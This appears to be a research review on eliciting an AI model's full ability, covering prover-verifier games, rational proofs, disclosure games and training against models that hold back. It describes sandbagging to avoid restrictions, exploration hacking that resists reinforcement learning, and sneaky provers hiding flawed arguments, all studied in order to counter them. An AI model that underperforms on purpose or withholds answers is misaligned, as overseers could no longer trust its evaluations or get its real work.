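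| Helpful prover | Average reward in the helpful role | Verifier's loss on its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Can solve 80 and solves 80 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Can solve 80 and solves 60 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Can solve only 60 and solves 60 | −0.2 | 0 |

If a model that can solve 80 of 100 problems solves 60, only the helpful half of the prover's reward changes. The verifier's loss stays at zero because it correctly rejects the wrong answers, and soundness is unaffected. The developer can use the answer key to see that 40 answers were wrong, which a verifier without the key might miss, but can't use it to determine whether the model could have solved 20 of them.

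The theorem's step from equilibrium to completeness no longer applies if the helpful prover holds back. In the proof, if the prover gets a problem wrong, replacing its answer with a correct one raises its reward, so it wasn't playing its best response and the strategies weren't an equilibrium. A prover that holds back isn't playing its best response either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct.

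As in debate, training can correct this only if the model sometimes produces the better answers. If it never solves a problem, the reward that Kirchner and colleagues used in practice gives the smallest penalty to a wrong solution that scores just above the average.

Holding back in the sneaky role could be more dangerous, because it can undermine soundness. The soundness proof relies on the sneaky prover using any trick that works, just as the completeness proof relies on the helpful prover giving any correct answer it can. Suppose the model knows a kind of flawed argument that would fool the verifier but never uses it in training. The verifier's loss can still reach zero, since it counts only the solutions the model writes. The model could then use the flawed argument later, on a question with no answer key. Attacks by separately trained provers would help only if one of them found the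 same flaw. Nothing in the 2024 results suggests that the model was holding back in this way.

The game can also reward a worse answer even when the model has no motive to give one. On the speed-up task, suppose any rewrite that passes the tests and runs at least 3 times as fast counts as correct. The model writes a plain 4x rewrite that the verifier scores 0.95, and an intricate 10x rewrite that it scores 0.6. Both are correct, so the 4x rewrite must earn the higher reward because it is more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues use a similar example to explain why legibility matters, in which a very capable AI writes efficient code that people can't follow. A developer may reasonably prefer the slower program there, but the game rewards the more convincing program regardless of how much slower it is.

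The legibility tax also leaves the prover less accurate than it could have become, since training for correctness alone produced a more accurate one. Part of the cause may be that the helpful and sneaky roles share weights. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, while the model was also learning to write wrong solutions in the sneaky role.

### Separating the solver from the translator

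Kirchner and colleagues suggested reducing the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for checking. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They first trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for correctness alone. They then froze the solver and trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a smaller verifier could check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and argues for a different one.

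On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, so the accuracy loss almost disappeared. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because their version lost much more accuracy than the 20 points lost in the original experiment. Kim and Lee note that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy.

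They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their samples gives reason to doubt that they did. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The final faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer 168. The sneaky translation takes the same two steps and stops at 126. The faithful translation is shorter than it was before training, but it omits the addition, which is the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

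Decoupling removes one cause of lost accuracy, because the solver no longer loses correct answers by being trained to satisfy a verifier. It doesn't change the outcome if the solver deliberately underperforms. Kim and Lee's theorem treats the solver as fixed, so its equilibria contain a faithful translator whether the solver gets 57% of the problems right or none. The solver's correctness still depends entirely on reinforcement learning with an answer key.

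The new reward trains the translator to withhold corrections. If the translator notices that the solver is wrong, correcting the answer counts as unfaithful and earns −2, the lowest reward for failing the role. Repeating the wrong answer usually earns more, provided that the verifier scores it above average. This is a sensible way to keep the translator from inventing answers, but it also prevents the system from adopting a better answer after the solver has finished.

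### Questions beyond the verifier's knowledge

*Trust but Verify*, from May 2026, uses existing models without further training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that the verifier can examine separately. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. It can pass the remaining questions to a stronger model or a person.

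The tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder benchmark. The published percentages imply the following rates of acceptance without a change of answer:

| Prover and verifier | Benchmark | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 5% |
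| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 84% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 23% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 68% | 39% |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so its approval was slight evidence against an answer. The proposed explanation is that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Stronger verifiers did better on the same benchmark, though Sonnet 4.6 still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

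*Trust but Verify* presents this failure as a warning sign that a developer could notice without knowing the correct answers. That seems mistaken, because the gap in accuracy between accepted and unaccepted answers can't be calculated without an answer key. A developer could measure the gap on similar questions with known answers, but would have to assume that the verifier would judge the new ones as reliably.

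The protocol explicitly assumes an honest prover that defends its best answer. If a prover instead knows the right answer but supports it with weak claims, the verifier rejects it, and the developer sees fewer high-confidence answers, though these may still be very accurate. A strict verifier has much the same effect on an honest prover. The GPT-5.4 pair failed to report 71 of its 154 right answers with high confidence, and the acceptance rates alone can't show whether weak arguments or a strict verifier was the cause. Testing the same prover with a different verifier might help to separate the two.

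If a prover starts with a wrong answer and gives the right one when challenged, the system leaves the corrected answer out of the high-confidence set because it treats any change of answer as a sign of uncertainty. This is reasonable for an honest prover that was unsure. But the protocol doesn't reward accepted answers or penalize rejected ones, so a prover loses nothing by deliberately withholding its best answer.

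## Payment and disclosure schemes that penalise silence

A developer can penalise a model for withholding information. Theories of rational proofs and disclosure games, both older than today's language models, describe when this kind of penalty works. In a rational proof, the verifier pays the prover using a formula that rewards the correct answer most. In a disclosure game, a buyer treats a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality and offers less.

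### Paying for the correct answer

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, replaced the untrusted prover with one that wants money. Their verifier does not check the answer. It pays a reward $R$ that depends on the answer and on some random choices, and the correct answer $f(x)$ to a question $x$ must have the highest expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, f(x))] > \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{for every } y \neq f(x).$$

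Their main example is a counting problem. A logical formula has $n$ true-or-false variables, and the verifier wants to know how many of the $2^n$ possible settings make the formula true. With 20 variables there are about a million settings. The prover states a count, which amounts to claiming that a share $q$ of the settings work. The verifier then tries one setting at random, and records $b = 1$ if it works and $b = 0$ if it doesn't. A simple quadratic rule pays

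$$R = 1 - (b-q)^2 .$$

If the true share is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2 .$$

The prover controls only the last term, which is zero when it reports the truth. If the true share is 0.3, an honest report earns 0.79 on average and a report of 0.1 earns 0.75, so the misreport costs 0.04. (Azar and Micali use a version with two terms, which doubles the loss to 0.08.)

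The penalty for reporting 0.5 is also 0.04, so the rule penalises understatement as heavily as overstatement. Soundness does not penalise understatement. A sound verifier would accept the claim "at least a tenth of the settings work" from a prover that knew the share was 0.3.

In exchange, the verifier gives up soundness. It never rejects a report, so a prover that wants it to believe 0.1 can report 0.1 and accept a lower average payment. When the one setting the verifier tries doesn't work, which happens 70% of the time, this prover gets 0.99 and an honest prover gets 0.91. It does worse on average because it gets 0.19 instead of 0.51 when the setting works.

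An ordinary interactive proof can also include payment. Azar and Micali let the prover choose whether to prove "yes" or "no", and pay it 1 if the verifier accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. A prover that could tell two graphs apart but answered at random in every round would almost certainly be paid 0.

If the reward involves no randomness, the problems that rational proofs can solve are optimisation problems in which a fast program scores each candidate. The speed-up task has this form, with the timer as the scoring program, so a rational prover submits the fastest possible rewrite. Elicitation completeness follows almost by definition, because the prover, by assumption, maximises its payment and has unlimited computing power. Azar and Micali leave open whether a verifier can distinguish a knowledgeable expert from one with limited computing power.

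They also point out that the prover doesn't have to be greedy and could be any process whose output maximises the reward. One could try to produce such a process by reinforcement learning, though this application is an inference and holds only if training finds the maximum.

### When the prover has something else to gain

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) describes a rational prover as one that may lie, "but only to increase his payment". A prover with another reason to lie will weigh what it gains from the lie against the payment it loses. If it gains 0.05 from having the verifier believe 0.1, and loses only 0.04 in payment, it will lie. Multiplying the payments by 100 would raise that loss to 4.

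Small lies are harder to deter, because the loss is the square of the error. Suppose the prover gains $k$ for each unit by which it understates the share. Understating it by $d$ is then worth

$$kd - d^2,$$

which is largest when $d = k/2$. With $k = 0.1$, the prover reports 0.25 instead of 0.3. Paying ten times as much reduces the understatement from 0.05 to 0.005, but no finite payment removes it entirely if the prover can report any share it likes.

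In the counting problem, the smallest possible lie is a count that is off by one. With 20 variables, this lie costs the prover about $9 \times 10^{-13}$ of the maximum payment, or about a ten-thousandth of a cent if the maximum is a million dollars. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* describes this as a barrier to practical use, since an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. The speed-up task is less exposed to this problem because the two rewrites are 6 points apart.

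A prover might also lie in one round to earn more in later ones. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the payments. If the smallest possible lie costs $\Delta$, each round pays at most

$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

times as much as the round before. With $\Delta = 0.04$, the second round pays less than 4% as much as the first, and the third about 0.15%. The prover can then never recover what it loses by lying. This works for gains within the protocol, whose size the verifier controls. It does nothing about gains outside it, such as avoiding a restriction that would follow a high score.

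### Why sellers reveal what they know

Disclosure games penalise silence without a special payment formula. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the contents but can be vague or say nothing. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. The buyer assumes the worst consistent with what the seller says, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

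The same reasoning works even if buyers begin with a generous view of silence. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides by Smith, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more disclose their grades, the silent students average 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by disclosing, which lowers the silent group's average to 2.45, and the process repeats. Economists call this unravelling. It stops only at 2.0, where a student has nothing to gain from disclosure.

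In the general case, let $P$ be the price buyers pay a silent seller. Every seller whose quality is above $P$ discloses it, so silent sellers have quality $P$ or less. If their quality varies, their average is below $P$, and buyers are paying too much. The only consistent outcome is that every seller discloses except those with the lowest quality.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal several pieces of data but can't falsify them. In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant information. Having the verifier commit first excludes the useless equilibrium of a prover-verifier game in a similar way.

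Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, and he calls this an extreme assumption. It means that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which no test suite can do for the speed-up task.

Limited attention is less of a problem. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. This would help a developer who had time to test only one rewrite, provided that the model acted to impress the developer.

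### When the seller may have no evidence

A seller might be silent because it has nothing to show. Dye (1985) studied in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, a manager may not have the information. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2010) explain in *Inference from non-disclosure* that such a manager can't credibly say so.

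Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller has evidence of it with probability 1/2. Sellers with evidence disclose it if their quality is at least some threshold $T$. Two groups are silent:

- Sellers without evidence make up 1/2 of all sellers, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Sellers with evidence of a quality below $T$ make up $T/2$ of all sellers, and their average quality is $T/2$.

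The average quality of a silent seller is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac{T}{2}\cdot\tfrac{T}{2}}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac{T}{2}} = \frac{1+T^2}{2(1+T)} .$$

A seller exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns $T$, and silence, which earns this average. Setting the two equal gives

$$T^2 + 2T - 1 = 0, \qquad T = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41 .$$

Sellers with evidence of a quality below about 0.41 stay silent and make up 29% of the silent group. Their quality averages only 0.21, but buyers pay them 0.41 because they can't tell them apart from sellers who have no evidence.

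If the probability of having no evidence is $p$, the same calculation gives $T = \sqrt p/(1+\sqrt p)$. The threshold falls to zero as $p$ does, but slowly. Even if only 1% of sellers lack evidence, sellers who have evidence but whose quality is below 0.09 can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

A developer looking for the best answer could accept this kind of silence, because every seller above the quality threshold still discloses and buyers miss only evidence of poor quality.

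Disclosure costs can also keep good evidence hidden. In the slides by Smith, a seller pays a fixed cost $c$ to disclose, perhaps for an audit. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every seller is informed, sellers with quality below $2c$ stay silent. At a cost of 0.1, sellers below 0.2 stay silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more, all of them do, even the best.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations for silence, disclosure costs and lack of evidence. Each seller has a private disclosure cost, which is infinite for a seller without evidence. A seller discloses when its quality minus this cost is at least the price it would get by staying silent. The framework also allows the cost to rise with quality, which matters for a model that could lose something by scoring high.

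### Wanting to look weak

Sellers in these games want buyers to rate them highly, whereas a model that sandbags to avoid restrictions aims for a low rating. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes such a model as underperforming "to appear less capable than it actually is", so that a high score does not trigger additional scrutiny or containment. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts a study in which a model was told that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It did worse than without this instruction, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) formally models rational agents that sandbag because it is optimal.

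Grossman, Milgrom and Dye wrote about sellers and managers, so applying their results to an AI model is an inference. Suppose a farmer pays tax on apples instead of selling them. The farmer can show an inspector 10 apples to prove that there are at least 10, but can't prove that there are no others in the barn. A farmer with 80 apples can therefore also show just 10. A farmer who really has only 10 would like to stand out, but has no way to prove that there are no more.

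Unravelling depends on both what the sender wants and what it can prove:

| | Can prove only "at least this many" | Can prove only "at most this many" |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants a high estimate** | Reveals the true number | Stays silent |
| **Wants a low estimate** | Stays silent | Reveals the true number |

The apple seller is in the top left cell and the taxed farmer is in the bottom left. A model doing the speed-up task can prove only that it is at least capable of the 4x rewrite, because a stronger model can always submit the same rewrite. However good the tests are, checking evidence prevents overstatement but not understatement.

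*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that unravelling occurs in the classical games because, whenever several types of sender look the same to the receiver, at least one strictly prefers to separate from the rest. Among models that all submit 4x to seem weak, the weakest would prefer to separate, but it has no way to do so.

Like Grossman's sceptical buyer, an inspector could assume the worst and tax every farmer on a full barn. Nobody would then gain by hiding apples, but a farmer with 10 would pay the same as one with 100. Similarly, a developer could restrict every model as if it had the most dangerous abilities that the tests don't exclude. This would remove the reason to sandbag on those tests, but it would also restrict harmless models. It would not help with the speed-up task, because assuming that a model can write the 10x rewrite does not produce the rewrite.

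Economists have studied firms that hide good news. In one model that Smith describes, a firm wants investors to think well of it, but signs of high demand may attract a competitor. In another, the firm discloses only moderate values in some equilibria. Capability thresholds could likewise lead an AI model to hide high ability if it benefits from high ratings until they bring restrictions. Suppose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every AI model can prove its exact ability or stay silent, and proving more than 0.8 brings restrictions that lower its payoff by 0.6. Under the rule of Bertomeu and colleagues, there is then an equilibrium in which models below 0.43 and above 0.8 stay silent. Silent models are rated 0.43, the average ability of the two groups combined, while even the most able model would get only 0.4 by disclosing.

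Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example if the developer treats every silent model as having no ability. Bertomeu and colleagues propose a selection rule that favours the equilibrium with the highest price for silence, which here is the first outcome. A real model could also submit work that scores just below 0.8 instead of staying silent, an option the example leaves out.

A sender who wants a high rating may withhold even good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that announcing an achievement can look bad if fairly mediocre people could also have attained it, since the weakest of those who have it gain most from mentioning it. They tested this by examining when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. It can help such a sender if a third party reports the news or if disclosure is compulsory. Compulsory disclosure would work for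 a degree, because a university can confirm it, but no third party has a record of the programs a model could have written.

### Making understatement costly

One way to restore the result is for the developer to learn the best the model can do from a source the model doesn't control. If the developer already knows that the model can produce a 10x rewrite, submitting a 4x one no longer makes the model look weaker. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team was given the related task of distinguishing models that deliberately underperform from benign ones.

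Whether this is enough depends on the model's motive. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions from one that holds back effort on safety work, such as a security review. A developer who knows the ceiling of the first model's ability can apply the restrictions anyway. Seeming capable may not matter to the second model, which aims to keep the work from being done well, so the developer would have to give it an incentive to do better.

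That reason could be a penalty for poor work, as long as the model cares more about the penalty than about holding back. If the model values the timer's points, it loses 6 of them by submitting a 4x rewrite instead of a 10x one, so it submits the 10x rewrite if withholding it is worth less than 6 points. Adding 6 points to every score would raise the reward for a 4x rewrite without changing the incentive, because only the difference between scores matters. Azar and Micali similarly add a constant to their scoring rule to avoid negative payments. Competition between debaters can provide a similar incentive where there is no timer.

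A penalty for poor work will also fall on a model that is really limited to 4x. Paying that model less may be tolerable. Harsher penalties, such as discarding the model, would fall equally on weak models that have done nothing wrong, and would not make them more capable.

To penalise withholding without punishing inability, the developer has to base payment on the gap between what the model submits and the best it can do, its ceiling. If two models both submit 4x, one with a ceiling of 4x would lose nothing and one with a ceiling of 10x would lose 6 points. But if the developer overestimates the weaker model's ceiling at 10x, that model also loses 6 points, and if the developer underestimates the stronger model's ceiling at 4x, the stronger model can withhold without penalty. If the estimate comes from the model's earlier scores, a model that plans ahead can keep those low too.

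## Experiments in training models that hold back

A developer who can train a model may not need to estimate its maximum performance or find an incentive that motivates it, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the model is trying to score well. On the speed-up task, training should bring out the 10x rewrite if the model sometimes produces it. If the model always withholds the rewrite, on-policy training can't reinforce it, because that kind of training works only on answers the model produces.

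### Answers that never get a score

Suppose a training run makes 16,000 attempts at the speed-up task. Each attempt gives the 10x rewrite with probability $\pi$ and the 4x rewrite otherwise. The chance that the 10x rewrite appears at least once is

$$1-(1-\pi)^{16{,}000}.$$

| Probability per attempt | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | over 99.999% |
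| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 1.6% |

If the rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each attempt, the developer would need about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table uses a fixed $\pi$, which is a fair approximation until the rewrite first appears, because no reward has favoured it yet.

A better timer would not change these numbers. To see why, treat each program $y$ as a single choice, and let $z_y$ be its logit, the number from which the model computes the probability $\pi(y)$ of writing it. If $r(y)$ is the program's score and $J$ is the average score over all attempts, a small increase in $z_y$ changes the average at the rate

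$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

The grader determines the scores in the bracket, which comes to about 6 points for the 10x rewrite. The factor in front is the probability that the model writes that rewrite. If the probability is one in a thousand, the product is about 0.006, and if it is one in a million, the product is 0.000006. Making the reward for the fast program a thousand times larger would bring the average back up, but that average is taken over many possible training runs. The rewrite never appears in about 98% of them, so the larger reward has no effect in those runs.

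The arithmetic is the same whether the model avoids the 10x rewrite on purpose or just never writes that kind of program. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* considers the deliberate case and points out that the model might have to be very reliable. If it slips once in a thousand attempts, the training algorithm gets 16 chances to reinforce the better answer, and each correction might also weaken the model's tendency to hold back elsewhere.

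### Groups with equal scores

A popular training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has its own version of the problem. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

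*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that if every answer gets the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero, whatever that reward is, and so is the update. (Strictly, the fraction is 0/0, but implementations usually add a tiny number to $\sigma$.) The model therefore learns nothing from eight 4x rewrites, and it would also learn nothing from eight 10x rewrites or eight programs that crash.

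Group methods are good at using a better answer once they have one. With one 10x rewrite and seven 4x ones, the average is 4.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.98, so the 10x rewrite gets $A = 2.65$ and the others get −0.38 each. A single 5x rewrite among seven 4x ones would also get 2.65, because dividing by $\sigma$ removes the effect of the gap's size.

For pass-or-fail rewards with a success rate of $p$, the chance that all the answers in a group get the same result is

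$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

With groups of eight and $p$ at one in a thousand, 99.2% of groups carry no information, which leaves about 16 useful groups out of 2,000. More than half the groups carry none whenever $p$ is below about 8%. This can also happen with models that have no reason to hold back. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies models whose answers had become too uniform after too much fine-tuning, and reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point in training.

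The group doesn't need many successes to be useful. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of the update for $k$ successes depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

which is 0.33 for one success in eight, and 0.5 for four. One success thus gives about two thirds of the largest possible value.

One proposed way to learn from unanimous groups, described in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), is to give every correct answer +1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. A group of eight failures then pushes the model away from all eight answers. This helps a model that succeeds now and then, but does little for an answer with a probability of one in a million. When an algorithm lowers the probability of one answer, the others gain roughly in proportion to the probability they already have, so the 10x rewrite gets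 about a millionth of what the failures lose.

The fix also depends on where the developer sets the pass mark. If any correct rewrite over 3x counts as a success, eight 4x rewrites each earn +1, and training makes the model more likely to submit them. Ordinary GRPO would leave the model unchanged in this case.

### A critic that agrees with false answers

In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues ran two training experiments on withholding in debate. In a companion post, Brown and colleagues list five things that must happen for reinforcement learning to remove an unwanted behaviour directly. Training must include inputs that bring the behaviour out. The model must sometimes depart from the behaviour, the departure must change the reward, and the reward must change the model. The change must then carry over to other inputs. The sampling argument is about models that never depart from the behaviour,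 but the models in these experiments did, and recovery was still slow.

In one experiment, a fixed model called the liar answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and gave false answers to half of them. A critic, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had to agree or disagree with each answer. The researchers had prepared the critic to accept false answers about health while judging other subjects normally. They used only questions that the critic got right when asked directly, so when it accepted a false answer about health, it probably had the knowledge to reject that answer.

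The critic then trained with a perfect judge that gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The critic could not do well by always disagreeing, since the liar was truthful half the time. The share of false health answers that the critic caught rose from 0.08 to about 0.74 after 6,380 training steps. The last three measurements were 0.58, 0.64 and 0.74, so the share was still rising. A control critic without the special preparation had levelled off near 0.9 much earlier.

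The perfect judge therefore partly corrected the critic, and more training might have corrected it fully. The test set for these figures had only about 54 questions, so the 95% interval around the final value is roughly 0.61 to 0.84. That is enough to show that the critic was still behind the control, but not to predict where it would have levelled off.

This critic was also fairly easy to correct. It caught 8% of the false answers from the start, and if every question had the same 8% chance, about half of all groups of eight verdicts would contain a correct one. To give training the best chance of success, Brown and colleagues also chose a method that could learn from groups in which every verdict was wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether training could correct a critic that would catch only one false answer in a million.

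Weaker judges slowed recovery. When the critic accepted a false health answer, an imperfect judge penalised it with probability $c$ and otherwise rewarded it as if it had been right. Accepting the answer therefore brought an average reward of $1-c$, while rejecting it brought 1. Rejecting it was always better, but only by 0.1 when $c = 0.1$. The gap between the prepared critic and the control grew steadily as $c$ fell.

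A judge that rewards a false answer is an unsound verifier, so better soundness did help the developer here by making the honest verdict more rewarding. It is less clear how much of the delay came from the smaller reward and how much from noise, since these judges also penalised at random. Separating the two would require a judge that always gave a reward of exactly $1-c$, which the researchers did not try.

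Brown and colleagues tried two language models as judges. Both led to about the same recovery as an artificial judge with the same catch rate, or slightly less. This may be because a language model tends to miss the same false answers every time, so the critic is never penalized for accepting them. Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Learning that stays on one topic

In the other experiment, two debaters trained against each other. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and initially gave wrong answers on every subject. During training, they were instructed to keep holding back on health questions and to answer normally on everything else. The rewards were zero-sum, and the judge was either a program with the answer key or another Qwen3 model.

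Accuracy on other subjects recovered towards the model's original level, so the training itself worked. Accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly, and even more slowly when the debates had more rounds. Longer debates also slowed recovery on other subjects, but by less.

The debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others, which suggests that these copies of the same model weren't colluding to withhold the right answer. They also weren't very good at holding back. When they reasoned about doing it, the judge usually penalised them, and the choice of judge made little difference. In the critic experiment, by contrast, a lenient judge mattered a lot because it was lenient towards exactly the behaviour that training was meant to remove.

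Brown and colleagues concluded that learning had stopped transferring between topics, which they call generalisation splitting. Normally, a model that learns to answer history questions correctly also gets better at health questions. Here, the debaters began health questions by reasoning about how to hold back, which may have made the situation too different from those where they had learned to answer correctly for that learning to transfer.

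To test this, the researchers varied the share of health questions in training, with and without the instruction to hold back. The table shows what happened to accuracy on health questions:

| Health questions in training | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Barely improved | Recovered quickly |
| About 14%, the usual share | Recovered slowly | Recovered quickly |
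| 50% | Recovered as fast as other subjects | Recovered quickly |

Without the instruction, the mix of subjects in training made no real difference, and training on other subjects alone was almost enough to restore accuracy on health. With the instruction, the debaters improved on health only to the extent that they trained on health questions. Raising the share of health questions brought the recovery rates with and without the instruction together, which should not have happened if the debaters had been resisting training effectively.

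This is good evidence that lost transfer caused most of the gap, but it doesn't show why the transfer was lost. In a further test, having the debaters write a haiku before answering each health question did not have the same effect. Brown and colleagues suspect the extra reasoning has to be relevant to the answer, but they say they don't fully understand the effect and that another explanation may turn out to be better.

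The result partly supports debate. The judge penalised withholding when it happened, and enough debates on the affected topic removed it. But a developer usually won't know which topic is affected, so Brown and colleagues don't consider changing the mix of topics a realistic countermeasure. Each of their runs contained 32,768 debates, about 4,600 of them on health. If the model had held back on a topic that came up once in 10,000 questions, a run of that size would have included about three debates on it.

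They see the two experiments as initial evidence that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because debate relies on weak judges and long exchanges before any reward. That seems plausible, but longer debates can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to holding back. In an experiment cited in their companion post, Wells and colleagues trained the same base model to debate mathematics without instructing it to underperform, and extra rounds still lowered its accuracy.

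The models were also small by current standards and answered multiple-choice questions, whereas debate is meant for problems that a judge can't easily check. Each experiment used only one kind of prepared model. The researchers tested no realistic countermeasures, and say these might easily break the behaviour they had created.

Outside debate, Jang and colleagues found that specially trained models could resist reinforcement learning on selected tasks.

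### Training on example solutions

Supervised training avoids the sampling problem because the developer supplies the answer. Suppose someone has written a 10x rewrite, $y^{*}$, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. The training algorithm raises the logarithm of its probability, and the effect of the logit is now

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y^{*})}{\partial z_{y^{*}}} = 1 - \pi(y^{*}).$$

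This is almost 1 when $\pi(y^{*})$ is one in a million, and it shrinks only as the model becomes likely to write the program. An answer the model almost never produces therefore gets the strongest push, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets almost none.

Early results were encouraging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied language models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, that showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to measure the hidden ability, then measure how much of it training recovered without the password.

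On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each one contains so little information. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered the ability in other subjects too. This transfer result is much more encouraging than the one from the debate experiment.

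Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without any examples. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, trained on its best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability at writing and criticising code, but it did worse on mathematics, where the model's visible answers were so poor that correct ones were rare. When the visible answers were random text, the model didn't improve because there was nothing useful to reinforce. These results match the prediction of the sampling argument, and they also show that reinforcement learning often works when a model occasionally gives a good answer.

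More recent work with larger models also found that training on examples works quickly. Jang and colleagues applied supervised training to a 14-billion-parameter model that answered biology questions with a search tool but held back in some contexts. After 10 training steps on example solutions, its accuracy in those contexts rose from 80% to 98%, matching a model that had never held back. On a coding benchmark, recovery took about 80 to 100 steps.

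The coding examples came from a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers kept only the good solutions. This result is useful for oversight because the examples need not come from a model as strong as the one being trained. However, the weaker model must produce some good solutions, and a grader must be able to identify them. Jang and colleagues call the recovery encouraging but expected, since their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do so through narrow training.

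*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* studied two underperforming models based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A single correct demonstration from a stronger model restored each model's performance on the demonstrated task. One model gained about 35 percentage points on a computer security test, but its hidden ability accounted for only 13 of them, so the demonstration must also have taught it something new.

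Ordinary models also improved, by 10 points on some tests, so a developer who sees the score go up can't conclude that the model was holding back. This matters to someone who wants to know whether a model is untrustworthy. It matters less to someone who only wants the model's best work, because elicitation completeness requires getting the better answer, not knowing whether the model had held it back.

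### When nobody has an example

Examples are hardest to find where a developer most needs the model's help. If an engineer has already written a 10x faster version of a program, the developer can use that version. Training on such examples is therefore useful only if it helps the model speed up other programs, for which nobody has a fast version yet.

When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker Llama model to train models that hold back, the trained models outperformed the Llama model but often stayed far below their hidden ability. The researchers warn that training may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of any human demonstrator.

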